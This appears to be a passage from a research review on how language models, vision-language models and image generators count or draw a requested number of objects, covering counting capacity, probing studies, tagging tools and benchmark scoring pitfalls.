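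The error also appeared when the model answered in words, for example with "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so it did not come from writing the digits of the answer. But Gemini 3.7 Flash typically wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and it may have dropped a hundred in that reasoning. None of the other six models in this comparison made errors of a hundred, though most of them lose count long before numbers that large. Gemma 4 26B, which answered immediately, was most often wrong by ten.

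A circular code for the last digit, like the one language models use for written numbers, could produce errors of this kind. Dai and Fan found traces of such a code in open models, but when they rotated it, the models' answers rarely changed, and never to the number the rotation implied.

### The same row in other symbols

One of Gelman and Gallistel's counting principles is that any kind of thing can be counted. To test this, the researchers gave 16 models the same task with eleven combinations of symbol and separator. The table shows some of the capacities.

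| Model | a, commas | β, commas | a, spaces | a, section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 318 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 198 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 133 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 89 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 28 | 11 | 17 |

The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within models, so tokenization is not the main cause. These models seem to have learned something more closely tied to the particular text, since a counter that worked on items of any kind would not fall from 89 to 19 when the separator changed.

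The models still rank in roughly the same order whatever the symbols. Differences between models account for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and the symbols and separators for 6%. The rest comes from random variation between scans and from models reacting differently to the same symbols. Among six open models with similar capacities, however, the choice of symbols matters almost as much as the choice of model (30% against 39%).

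Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. A single scan can differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%, and five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities from 290 to 394.

This variation overturned one of the study's results. The study's first version reported that GPT-5.4 mini counted worse while also solving reasoning or coding problems, and concluded that counting and problem-solving draw on the same limited resource. In a later experiment, applying a rule to a row of digits seemed to cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 64% of normal, but the average of five scans was 108%. Repeated scans still showed that following a chain of links lowered Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third.

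Despite the variation, the pattern of wrong answers is distinctive enough to identify a model. The researchers tested eight differently named Claude models from a reseller and found nearly the same capacity and the same mistakes in all of them. The reseller later confirmed that all eight names referred to the same model.

### Why reasoning seldom helps

The researchers compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. They used token counts to check that the setting had worked. Reasoning took 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero, and half of the changes lay between −3 and +7 items. A few models changed much more. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 12 items to at least 70, and Gemma 4 26B fell from 83 to about 40.

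In 16 of the pairs, the reasoning model ran out of output tokens before wrong answers established its limit. With four times as many tokens, ten of the 16 still had no definite limit, and the median change over all 77 pairs would rise only to one item. Some models used all 32,768 tokens on rows of fewer than 100 items.

Dai and Fan read 697 pieces of written reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the visible steps. In 125, the model listed numbers and stopped at a round total, and in 96 it kept counting past the end of the row. Correct answers did not always come from the written steps either. One model gave up its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the models may have taken steps that the summary leaves out.

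Three of the models also did other long tasks that require keeping a value up to date:

- Following a chain of words, each of which points to another.
- Adding and subtracting a list of numbers, one after another.
- Following a table of rules that moves a machine between four states.

Claude Sonnet 5, which has a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links and was right on running totals of up to 320 steps, the longest tested. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of 115, was 97% accurate on the machine over the same range. Each line of the input is different in these tasks, so the model can match a value it has written down to its line. The researchers think this is why writing helps there and not with identical items. Gemini 3.7 Flash fits this pattern less well, because it began to fail at 276 additions and subtractions, below its counting capacity of 352.

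A more direct test of the idea used four objects that repeatedly swap places. The list of swaps is a complete record, so a model that reasons can go through it again. In 13 models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning multiplied the number of swaps they could follow by a median of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting. This is the best evidence for the explanation, but the size of the gain is uncertain because only one of the 13 models had a clearly established limit both with and without reasoning, and that model did not gain.

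### Inside six open models

The researchers also examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. They trained probes on rows of lengths that the models could count. In the best layer, the probes gave the exact number for 69% to 96% of held-out rows, and they were most often exact in the early layers. For rows too long for the models to count, the probes were exact at most 11% of the time.

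This seems to contradict the studies of short lists, such as Venkatesh's, in which a model often represented the right number internally but gave a wrong one. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra could also read the count inside two models with about 30 billion weights when the answers were wrong. They found that the internal states for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts.

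A probe can recover an approximate count without recovering the exact one, which may explain much of the disagreement. In five of Dai and Fan's six models, the count that probes read from the earliest layer examined kept rising just past the limit, but only by a third to a half for each added item. The probes had trained only on shorter rows, and probes trained on short lists fail on longer ones for that reason alone. So the 11% doesn't prove that the exact count is gone.

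To test whether the models use the running count, the researchers altered it at each item in the row, so that the state for the 10th item, for example, resembled the state for the 13th. If a model relied fully on this count, its answer would shift by the same amount. The answer moved by 0.52 for each item of shift in Gemma 4 26B, 0.43 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. It barely moved in Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.6 35B and Llama 3.3 70B, by 0.08 at most. The researchers altered only four layers in each model, so they may have missed the ones that matter in these three. When the row exceeded a model's capacity, the alteration did not change the answer in any of the models.

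They then tried to transplant a count from one row to another. In gpt-oss-20b, the experiment works like this:

1. The model reads a row of 12 items and, separately, a row of 20.
2. The researchers replace the internal states for the last eight items of the shorter row with those from the longer row, from the ninth layer or so upwards.
3. They add five more items to the shorter row and ask for the total.

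The model should answer 17 if it goes back to the text and 25 if it continues from the transplanted count. In tests with various lengths, gpt-oss-20b gave the exact transplanted total in 10 of 13 cases and was within one in 12. Replacing the states with the model's own changed nothing. Transplanting only the last one, two or four items did not transfer the count, so the count seems to be spread over several items. The method was less reliable in Gemma 4 26B, which needed 12 transplanted items and was exact in 9 of 20 cases, and in gpt-oss-120b, which was exact in 7 of 18. The evidence that a running count carries forward comes from three models, two of them from the same developer.

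A similar transplant in Gemma 4 26B sometimes changed the model's answer about where an object was after two swaps. When reasoning was turned on for cases where the answer had changed, the model went through the swaps again and gave the true location in 38 of 39 replies. A model can repair a damaged state this way only if the text lets it rebuild that state, which fits the explanation for why reasoning helps with swaps but not with identical items.

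In a row of identical items, the number of items is the same as the length of the row. When the researchers mixed the target symbol with others, the six models gave the right number only 10% to 48% of the time, although the numbers were well within their capacity. A high capacity may therefore partly reflect skill at judging length rather than counting. However, the models encoded the number of targets separately from the length of the row, and probes could read the number of targets to within one in 43% to 86% of cases.

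### Copying the row, or running a program

One line of code would solve the task by splitting the row at its commas and counting the parts. The study turned tools off, so a model with a low capacity might still count correctly if it had a code tool.

But a model that uses such a tool may first have to copy the row into it. Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy rows. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows exactly up to about 420 items, then began to leave out 50 to 200 at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 was exact up to about 448 items, then added up to 475 extra. A program given such a copy would count it correctly but return the wrong total for the original row. A tool that reads the original text directly avoids this problem.

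The copying results also show that a lack of landmarks can't be the only reason Claude Sonnet 5 fails to count past 89 identical items. It can copy 448 of them, even though a copied "a" is no easier to match to its original than a written number is. The researchers suggest that copying lets a model find its place again at every token. If so, a model that numbered each item as it copied might count much further. They found no prompt that raised capacity, but they tried little besides turning reasoning on and putting unrelated text before the task.

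### Counting and the length of tasks

Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with scores on 66 public benchmarks. One of the strongest relations was with time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. For the 24 models that also had a score on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the rank correlation between counting capacity and time horizon was 0.83.

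Better models tend to do better at everything, so the researchers removed the part of the correlation that the index could explain. That left a correlation of 0.74 for METR, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.87. The same correction reduced the correlations for two other benchmarks, Balrog and WeirdML, from 0.87 and 0.80 to 0.07 and 0.30. Screening dozens of benchmarks is likely to turn up some strong correlation by chance, but the METR result remained significant after a correction for the number screened (p < 0.004).

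Whether counting capacity helps predict a model's time horizon is much less certain. When the researchers predicted the horizons of each developer's models using the other developers' models, adding capacity to the index raised the share of variation explained from 81% to 90%. Resampling the models gave a 95% interval for this gain of −24 to +30 percentage points, and the researchers call the improvement suggestive rather than established. They also could not rule out model size as a common cause, because most developers on METR's list don't publish their models' sizes. Among 103 models whose size is public, capacity correlated at 0.69 with the total number of weights.

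Individual models can depart widely from the trend. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while capacity stayed near 600. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 224 minutes but counted to only 43 before running out of output tokens. The later Opus models with much lower capacities would have been a useful test, but METR's list does not include them.

The researchers also planned in advance a test of whether models that count further can follow more swaps when they answer without reasoning. The correlation across 22 models was 0.66, but it fell to 0.31 without the five from Anthropic. Most families had too few models to tell whether the relation holds within them.

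## Objects in pictures

A row of letters reaches a language model in order and already cut into tokens, but the objects in a photograph arrive neither ordered nor separated. A vision-language model cuts the image into small patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, using attention to bring in information from the other patches. The language model then reads these lists along with the question. One patch can contain parts of three apples, and one apple can cover twenty patches, so the model has to locate each object before it can count them.

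The encoder usually processes the image only once, so the language model can shift its attention between patches as it reasons, but it can't look at the image again as a person can by moving their eyes.

### From dots to photographs

The experiment in *Give the Model a Finger* used 682 images: 302 drawings of up to 200 dots or simple shapes, 180 photographs of 2 to 10 objects and 200 photographs of 8 to 80 objects. It compared nine models on 240 of them. It also estimated each model's range, the largest number of dots up to which its smoothed exact-match accuracy stays at or above 80%.

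| Model | Range on dots | Dots (up to 60) | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100% | 88.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96% | 92.2% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72% | 74.4% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48% | 65.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48% | 66.7% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36% | 71.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52% | 62.2% | 11% |
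| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54% | 58.9% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66% | 74.4% | 22% |

Every model was practically perfect up to four dots, as people are. Beyond that, the models' ranges differ by a factor of 50, though some estimates are very uncertain. Grok 4.20 has the shortest range but the fourth-best score on dots. It was tested on only some of the numbers, and the 95% interval for its range is 3 to 20.

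Counting objects in photographs is much harder. With four objects in a photograph, accuracy was between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. With 61 to 80 objects, even the two strongest models were right only 20% to 23% of the time, although both could count 150 dots. So most of their errors must come from picking out the objects, not from handling large numbers. Some errors may also occur because it is often debatable whether a half-hidden object counts.

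The models answered with only a number, but many first wrote out reasoning that the user doesn't see. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 tokens for this, and 3,146 for pictures of 150 dots, so its long range probably doesn't come from taking in all the objects at once. Turning hidden reasoning off reduced GPT-5 mini's range from 7 to 2 and Flash-Lite's from 7 to 4. The researchers couldn't turn it off for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

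Asking for visible reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, cutting its range from 150 to 80. The researchers read its 30 replies for pictures with 80 or more dots. In six, the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six answers were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates. Only eight of these 24 answers were exact, and on average the 24 were too low by 7.2. The model can therefore count or estimate, and it often estimates when there are many dots.

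### Marking each object

The researchers also gave the models tools for keeping track of what they had counted, as people do by pointing. A model could place a numbered tag at any position, enlarge part of the picture, grey out objects it had counted, or overlay a grid. The tools did not detect objects, so the model had to find each one itself. After each round of tagging, the model got the picture back with the tags drawn in and a request to check for missed objects and double tags.

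The tags also make it possible to see how a count goes wrong. A program matched them to the true positions of the objects, with at most one tag per object, and sorted the errors into three types:

- Omitted: an object has no tag.
- Duplicate: a tag is close to an object that already has one.
- Phantom: a tag is not close to any object.

These errors can cancel out. Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 32 for a photograph of 46 logs. With the tagging tool it answered 46, but only 44 of its 46 tags were on separate logs. The other two, a duplicate and a phantom, made up for two logs it had missed. Exact-match accuracy would score this answer as correct.

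The table shows errors per 100 objects, for dots and the more crowded photographs together, and how tagging affects accuracy for dots.

| Model | Omitted | Duplicate | Phantom | Dots correct, no tools | Dots correct, tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 | 48% | 36% |
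| Grok 4.5 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 | 48% | 18% |

Across nine models and three kinds of picture, tagging reliably raised accuracy in only two of 27 comparisons and reliably lowered it in four. It raised accuracy for Flash-Lite on dots, where the model's range rose from 7 to 20, and for Qwen3-VL-32B on photographs of up to ten objects.

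The main obstacle is that many models can't point precisely. Even when GPT-5 mini's tags were close enough to match an object, they were typically about 31 pixels from the object's centre, while a dot was 28 pixels wide. Gemini 3.7 Flash was typically about one pixel off, but its results on dots already left little room for improvement.

The models also rarely checked their work. Flash-Lite placed more tags after seeing the first ones in only 17% of runs. Its accuracy on a set of harder images rose from 39.9% to 45.5% when the request to check was removed. With that request, the model more often gave a total higher than its number of tags, and those totals were right only 17% of the time. Drawing the tags also did little for accuracy. Listing the coordinates without seeing them on the picture worked as well or better in 11 of 15 comparisons.

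A model could also have estimated the number first and then placed that many tags. To test this, the researchers secretly removed one correct tag before returning the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of runs, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. The researchers conclude that for models that point well, the tags are the computation. This seems too strong. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to place one tag at a time, it left 68% of the dots untagged but still gave the right number for 85% of the pictures, so it must have had another way of getting the answer.

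The experiment also tested Gelman and Gallistel's principle that the order of counting does not matter. Flash-Lite tagged the same 68 pictures once from top left to bottom right and once in reverse. It reached the same total on 44% of them, compared with 65% when it repeated an order. Part of this drop occurred because the reverse order was harder for the model, but a smaller effect remained when the researchers rotated the picture instead. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the order made almost no difference (86% against 87%).

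### Several kinds of object

Many real questions ask for a count of one kind of object among others. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models pictures of triangles, squares and circles, with 1 to 20 of each kind shown. Qwen2.5 72B did best, counting correctly 60% of the time with one kind of shape, 56% with two and 45% with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58% to 54% and then 30%, and GPT-4o from 44% to 39% and then 23%. All of these models are now old.

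The best score with only one kind of shape was 60%, which is hardly reliable counting, although it is reliable according to the paper's summary. The decline with more kinds is also hard to interpret. Each kind could have up to 20 shapes, so pictures with three kinds contained about three times as many shapes on the same canvas as pictures with one kind. The models may have done worse because of the crowding rather than the variety.

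One explanation for why variety might matter is the binding problem, which psychologists and neuroscientists first studied in people. Declan Campbell and colleagues applied it to vision-language models in 2024. If a network represents a scene only by how strongly it detects red, blue, circles and squares, a red circle with a blue square looks the same as a blue circle with a red square. To count the red circles, the network has to record which features belong to the same object. If it uses the same units for all the objects at once, their features can interfere, and more objects make interference more likely. People avoid the problem by attending to one object at a time.

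The account does not clearly predict whether variety helps or hurts counting. Different colours make neighbouring objects easier to tell apart, but they also give the network more features to mix up. Guo and colleagues found that random colours helped GPT-4o but hurt Qwen2.5 72B.

A better comparison keeps the number of objects the same. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, the pictures contained one to nine objects. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 90.6% of the time when all the objects had the same shape and colour, but only 67.0% when their shapes differed. Giving the varied shapes different colours raised accuracy to 79.3%. Variety alone can therefore make counting harder, although InternVL2-4B was slightly better with varied shapes. The model only had to count the objects, so it didn't need to match colours to shapes. Interference between features could still have made the objects harder to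 separate, but it may also have been less clear what counted as an object.

If interference is the problem, dealing with objects one by one should help. One task in the tagging experiment was to count red dots among equally many blue ones, and five models saw all 16 of these pictures. Tagging raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 31% to 63% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 38% to 56%, but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 50% to 19% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 25% to 19%. The fifth model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was always right. This is weak support for the binding account, because a model that can't point precisely can't really deal with the objects separately.

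### Familiar objects with unfamiliar numbers

A model can also answer without counting if it knows how many parts an object usually has. An Vo and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision-language models often give the usual number even when someone has altered the object in the picture.

Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026), in *HoloCount*, included 163 questions of this kind in a test of more than 20 models. They used Google's image generator to make pictures such as a lobster with one claw or a cat with three legs, which people then checked. Models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and early Qwen3 families mostly scored between 20% and 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 73.6%, but the use of Google's image generator may have given Google's models an advantage.

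Low accuracy alone does not prove that the models relied on what they knew, because small parts such as claws are also hard to see. But the same models do much better with whole objects. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, correctly answered 80.8% of ordinary questions about up to 20 everyday objects but 36.8% of questions about the altered pictures, even though lobsters and cats have few claws or legs to count. The language models that answered "one" for almost every letter similarly tended to give the most common answer.

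A model that resists this habit can still make other mistakes. Another 250 questions were about objects that weren't in the picture, so the correct answer was always zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 55.2%, the lowest of all the models, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.6%. Deng and colleagues suggest that training models to describe scenes in detail makes them too likely to report objects mentioned in the question, but they did not test this explanation.

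### Right counts inside wrong answers

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* looked for the correct count inside four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using four sets of 1,170 artificial pictures with one to nine objects. Three kinds of probe were trained on the internal state at the last token of the prompt. One kind predicted the true count, another the model's answer, and the third whether that answer was wrong.

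A probe that fitted the count with a single weighted sum did poorly, especially in the later layers. Probes that treated each number as a separate category, or placed the numbers on a circle, scored above 80% for the true count on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. InternVL2-4B answered only 35% to 43% of the questions correctly, so its probes must have been right for many pictures that the model got wrong. Probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than probes for the model's answer, much as in the studies of lists and letters.

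As in those studies, the probes may have relied on something other than the number of objects. The objects had a fixed size, so a probe could estimate the count from how much of the picture they covered. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, also found that probes could decode the number early in the vision encoder, but they trained the probes on dots whose total area grew with their number. In their behavioural tests, though, the stronger models did no worse when the total area stayed constant, so those models' answers did not depend on area.

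To find out whether the count affects the answer, the first team changed the internal state of InternVL2-1B while it was answering:

x′ = x + α × RMS(x) × (w_true − w_answer) / |w_true − w_answer|

Here x is the original state, RMS(x) is the typical size of its entries, and α sets the strength of the change. The vectors w_true and w_answer are the probe's weights for the true count and the model's original answer. The change pushes the state away from the wrong number and towards the right one.

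For pictures with varied shapes and colours, accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak of 46%. In two of the other sets it rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. Changes in random directions did not help, and very strong changes lowered accuracy even in the right direction. So the direction the probe found does influence the answer. But even at the peak, more than half of the answers were wrong, although every change pointed towards the true count. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used to correct a model in practice.

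Once trained, the probes that detect errors don't need the right answer, so they have a practical use. When such a probe predicted a mistake, the researchers told the model "That's definitely wrong" and asked again. This raised accuracy across the four models by an average of 5.3 percentage points on the artificial pictures and 6.4 on a set of real photographs. The largest gain was from 34.6% to 50.2%.

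The probe accounts for only part of the improvement. Asking again about every picture, whatever the probe predicted, worked at least as well as relying on the probe in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and picture set. It took more computation, though, and it lowered InternVL2-1B's accuracy on some sets by making the model change correct answers. For the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, the two methods never differed by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

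### How much depends on the test

A model can score well on some counting tests by estimating. Fu and colleagues made 10,800 pictures of apples, butterflies, human figures and dots, and asked seven open models to choose the number from a list: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100. Qwen3-VL-8B did best, with 84.0%, but this doesn't show that it can count reliably up to 100, because the larger options are far apart. Someone who was perfect up to four, had a Weber fraction of 0.15 above that and always chose the option nearest their estimate would score about 88% without counting.

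HoloCount tests exact counting, and scores depend heavily on the kind of question. The largest Qwen3.5 model got 92.9% of the ordinary questions right. For crowds of computer-drawn symbols, most open models scored below 10%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 49%. Gemini was within 5% of the true number in 79% of these pictures, compared with only 2% for Gemma 3 27B. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would be that close only 26% of the time, so Gemini was doing much more than ordinary estimation, even when it missed the exact number.

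Some questions also required arithmetic, such as how many more apples than oranges there are. InternVL3.5-38B scored 79.7% on ordinary questions and 35.0% on these. An error in either count usually makes the difference wrong, so even a model that subtracted perfectly would score lower. If the model counted each kind of object correctly 79.7% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get both counts right about 64% of the time. Counting errors may therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

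Some pictures that people find easy are very hard for the models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test whose tasks require looking at a picture repeatedly. In one task, the viewer counts separate loops of tangled rope, and in others they trace a path or compare shapes in different places. A program draws each problem exactly, and an image generator then turns it into a realistic scene.

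Three people solved 96.1% of the 85 problems on average, taking about half a minute for each. GPT-5.5 was the best model, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. In the five tasks that involve counting scattered items or regions, GPT-5.5 solved 3 of 25 problems (12%), while people solved about 95%. The human scores make it unlikely that the image generator often changed the correct answer. There were only five problems per task, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between them and people is too large to be chance.

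The models undercounted more as the true number grew. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the highest setting increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6% and cost nearly a hundred times as much. But on HoloCount, reasoning raised the accuracy of six Qwen3.5 models by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points. Reasoning seems to help when the model has already picked out the objects and only needs to keep track of them or do arithmetic. None of these tests includes GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may do considerably better.

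Letting models write image-processing code raised Claude Fable 5's score on ActiveVision to 50.6% and GPT-5.5's to 37.6%, but neither model counted any set of tangled loops correctly. In another task, the models had to count the regions enclosed by lines on a cobbled surface. For a connected drawing, this equals the number of line segments minus the number of junctions, plus one. GPT-5.5 used this formula, but its code found only 67 of the 77 segments and 56 of the 68 junctions, so it calculated 67 − 56 + 1 = 12 instead of 77 − 68 + 1 = 10.

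### Reading a diagram and counting over it

*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) separates errors in reading a diagram from errors in calculation by posing different questions about the same diagram. The main diagrams are grids of numbered points with some of the lines between neighbours missing. One question is how many routes lead from one corner to the opposite one without visiting any point twice. Another is how many spanning trees the grid has, which are sets of lines that connect all the points without forming a loop. One 4-by-5 grid of points has 200 such routes and 324,268 spanning trees. Both questions require reading the same lines, so a difference in accuracy must come mainly from the calculation.

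The models also had to write down the diagram before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash, set to low reasoning, answered 144 of 392 questions wrong, and in 115 of those it had copied the diagram perfectly. It also failed on the other 29 when given the diagram as text. The size of the answer mattered most. Each tenfold increase divided the odds of an exact answer by about 2.4, and for answers of at least a million, only 2 of 292 were exact.

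These are not typical counting questions, because 324,268 spanning trees cannot be counted by looking at a picture. In one task closer to ordinary counting, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to count the connected dark patches, between two and nine, in a grid of black and white squares, and it was right every time. On small, clean diagrams, the model could see well enough, and its mistakes came from calculations too long to carry out in its written reasoning. The study therefore does not show that models generally see well and count badly.

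When the model could run code, reading the picture became the main limit. For grids of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points, programs written from an exact list of the lines solved 57 of 60 problems. When the model had to read the picture and write the program in one step, it solved only six. A single missing line is enough to make the total wrong, and the model missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones.

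Liu repaired most of these errors by having the model read the picture twice, then showing it a close-up wherever the two readings disagreed. The model got every line right in 86 of 96 new grids when the second reading used a rotated copy, but in only 57 when it used the same upright picture. The two upright readings missed the same 113 lines, so comparing them did not reveal those errors. An upright and a rotated reading had only 7 or 23 missed lines in common, depending on the rotation.

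## Drawing a requested number of objects

In November 2026, people in China began asking AI tools to draw 13 eggs and sharing the results. Shangyou News (上游新闻) tried it on 19 November with the chatbot Doubao, which drew 12 eggs in neat rows (*生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？*). When the reporter then asked for 14, Doubao said it would add one egg to the previous picture, and drew 13. It also drew the wrong number when asked for 14 roses and 14 basketballs, and the chatbots Yuanbao and Qianwen made similar mistakes.

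According to Science and Technology Daily's (科技日报) *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？* (2026), one user asked nine image tools for 13 eggs, and four drew the right number on the first attempt. Li's (李) *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜 大模型还需要补哪些短板* (2026), from China National Radio, mentions wrong pictures with 12, 15 and 16 eggs. It quotes Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who put the usual first-attempt success rate at 30% to 50% for ten or more objects of the same kind.

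Li Bohan, a computer scientist in Nanjing, explained that eggs mostly come in boxes of 12, 16 or 30, so the training data contain few pictures of 13. Wang added that 13 is a prime number, so 13 eggs can't fill a rectangle. Both also said that the tools don't check the number of objects in the picture against the request.

Egg boxes may explain why Doubao drew 12, but they can't explain the results for roses and basketballs. Fourteen objects also fit neatly into two rows of seven. The missing check is a more general explanation, but it doesn't explain why the first drawing is wrong so often.

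### From noise to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, describe the version that many current models use. In training, a program mixes a picture x₀ with noise ε:

x(t) = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, t and a caption, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and takes a few dozen small steps in the opposite direction.

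A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt, including the number word, into lists of numbers. At every step, the image network uses attention to combine these lists with the unfinished picture. All parts of the picture take shape together, so the network doesn't draw the objects one at a time or keep a running total.

### Changing only the number

The same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture if the steps involve no further randomness. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, used this to test how the number word affects the picture. They kept the starting noise fixed, changed only the number in prompts such as "a photo of twelve cribs", and compared the pictures. Paid participants who never saw the prompts counted the objects in 3,088 pictures by clicking on each object.

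The main measure, called order, uses pairs of pictures that start from the same noise but contain different numbers of objects. It is the share of these pairs in which the larger request produced more objects. A model that counts correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the requested number scores about 0.5. The table shows the results for 16 kinds of object.

| Model | Order, requests of 2–8 | Order, requests of 12–25 | Exactly right, requests of 12–30 |
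|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |

All five models follow the requested number from two to eight. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 stop following it soon after ten. Stable Diffusion 3.5's median count stays between 4.5 and 8.5 objects for any request from 12 to 30, and FLUX.1-dev draws only one or two objects when asked for 30. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image follow the requested number loosely up to 25, with median counts that rise to between 16 and 20.

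The exact ranking is uncertain because the study used only 16 kinds of object. The 95% interval for order past ten is 0.43 to 0.69 for Stable Diffusion and 0.65 to 0.90 for Qwen-Image. But when compared on the same objects, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image each did better than the two weakest models. The study covered only open models, so its success rates don't apply to Doubao or the other commercial tools.

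### Why the usual scores miss this

Suppose a model estimates the requested number with a standard deviation of about 30%, twice the Weber fraction of 0.15 often used for people. It draws exactly 20 objects about 6.6% of the time when asked for 20, and about 5.0% of the time when asked for 25. A model that ignores the number draws 20 equally often in both cases, so telling the two models apart by exact answers would take thousands of pictures. Checking whether a model draws more objects for 25 than for 20 is much more sensitive. The estimating model does so in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for the model that ignores the number, so about 50 pairs would usually be enough.

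Real models also have this problem. On a separate set of objects, chosen because a detector could pick them out easily, SDXL drew the exact number only 4% of the time when asked for more than ten, the same as Stable Diffusion 3.5 in the table. But SDXL's order score was 0.78, so the number of objects it drew loosely followed the number requested.

Relative error can also mislead by favoring a model that ignores the requested number. Suppose a model always draws 16 objects. For requests of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30, its relative errors are 33%, 0%, 20%, 36% and 47%, an average of 27%. Yue and Vance found that a loose estimator with a standard deviation of about 45% would do worse, averaging 38%. The model that always draws 16 would also be exactly right for one of the five requests, or 20%, nearly matching Qwen-Image.

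A much larger benchmark has the same weakness. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on requests for 1 to 100 objects and scored them on essentially one minus the relative error. For requests of 26 to 50, always drawing 16 objects would score 0.44 if the detectors found them all, while SDXL scored 0.40 on the simpler version of the measure. For requests of 76 to 100, always drawing 16 would score 0.18, and the best of the four methods tested on the full benchmark scored 0.16. The comparison is not quite fair, because detectors miss objects in crowded pictures and half the prompts asked for defects such as blur or overlap. Still, scores this low don't show that a system is responding to the requested number at all.

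### What the number changes past ten

The number word still affects the picture even when a model no longer draws the requested number of objects. The next table compares several small changes in Stable Diffusion 3.5, using an automatic detector to count objects of 64 kinds. The figures are average changes in the logarithm of one plus the number of objects, so 0.51 means the number typically rises or falls by a factor of about 1.7.

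| What changed | Requests of 2, 4 and 8 | Requests of 12, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| The starting noise | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| "Twelve" to "12", and so on | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photo" to "photograph" | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Only the fine detail of the noise | 0.20 | 0.33 |

For small requests, changing the requested number affects the count far more than changing the noise or writing the same number in digits, and it moves the count in the right direction. Past ten, all three changes have about the same effect, and the larger request produces more objects in only half of the pairs whose counts differ. The layout is much more stable than the count when only the number changes. The large light and dark areas stay mostly in place, whereas new noise moves them.

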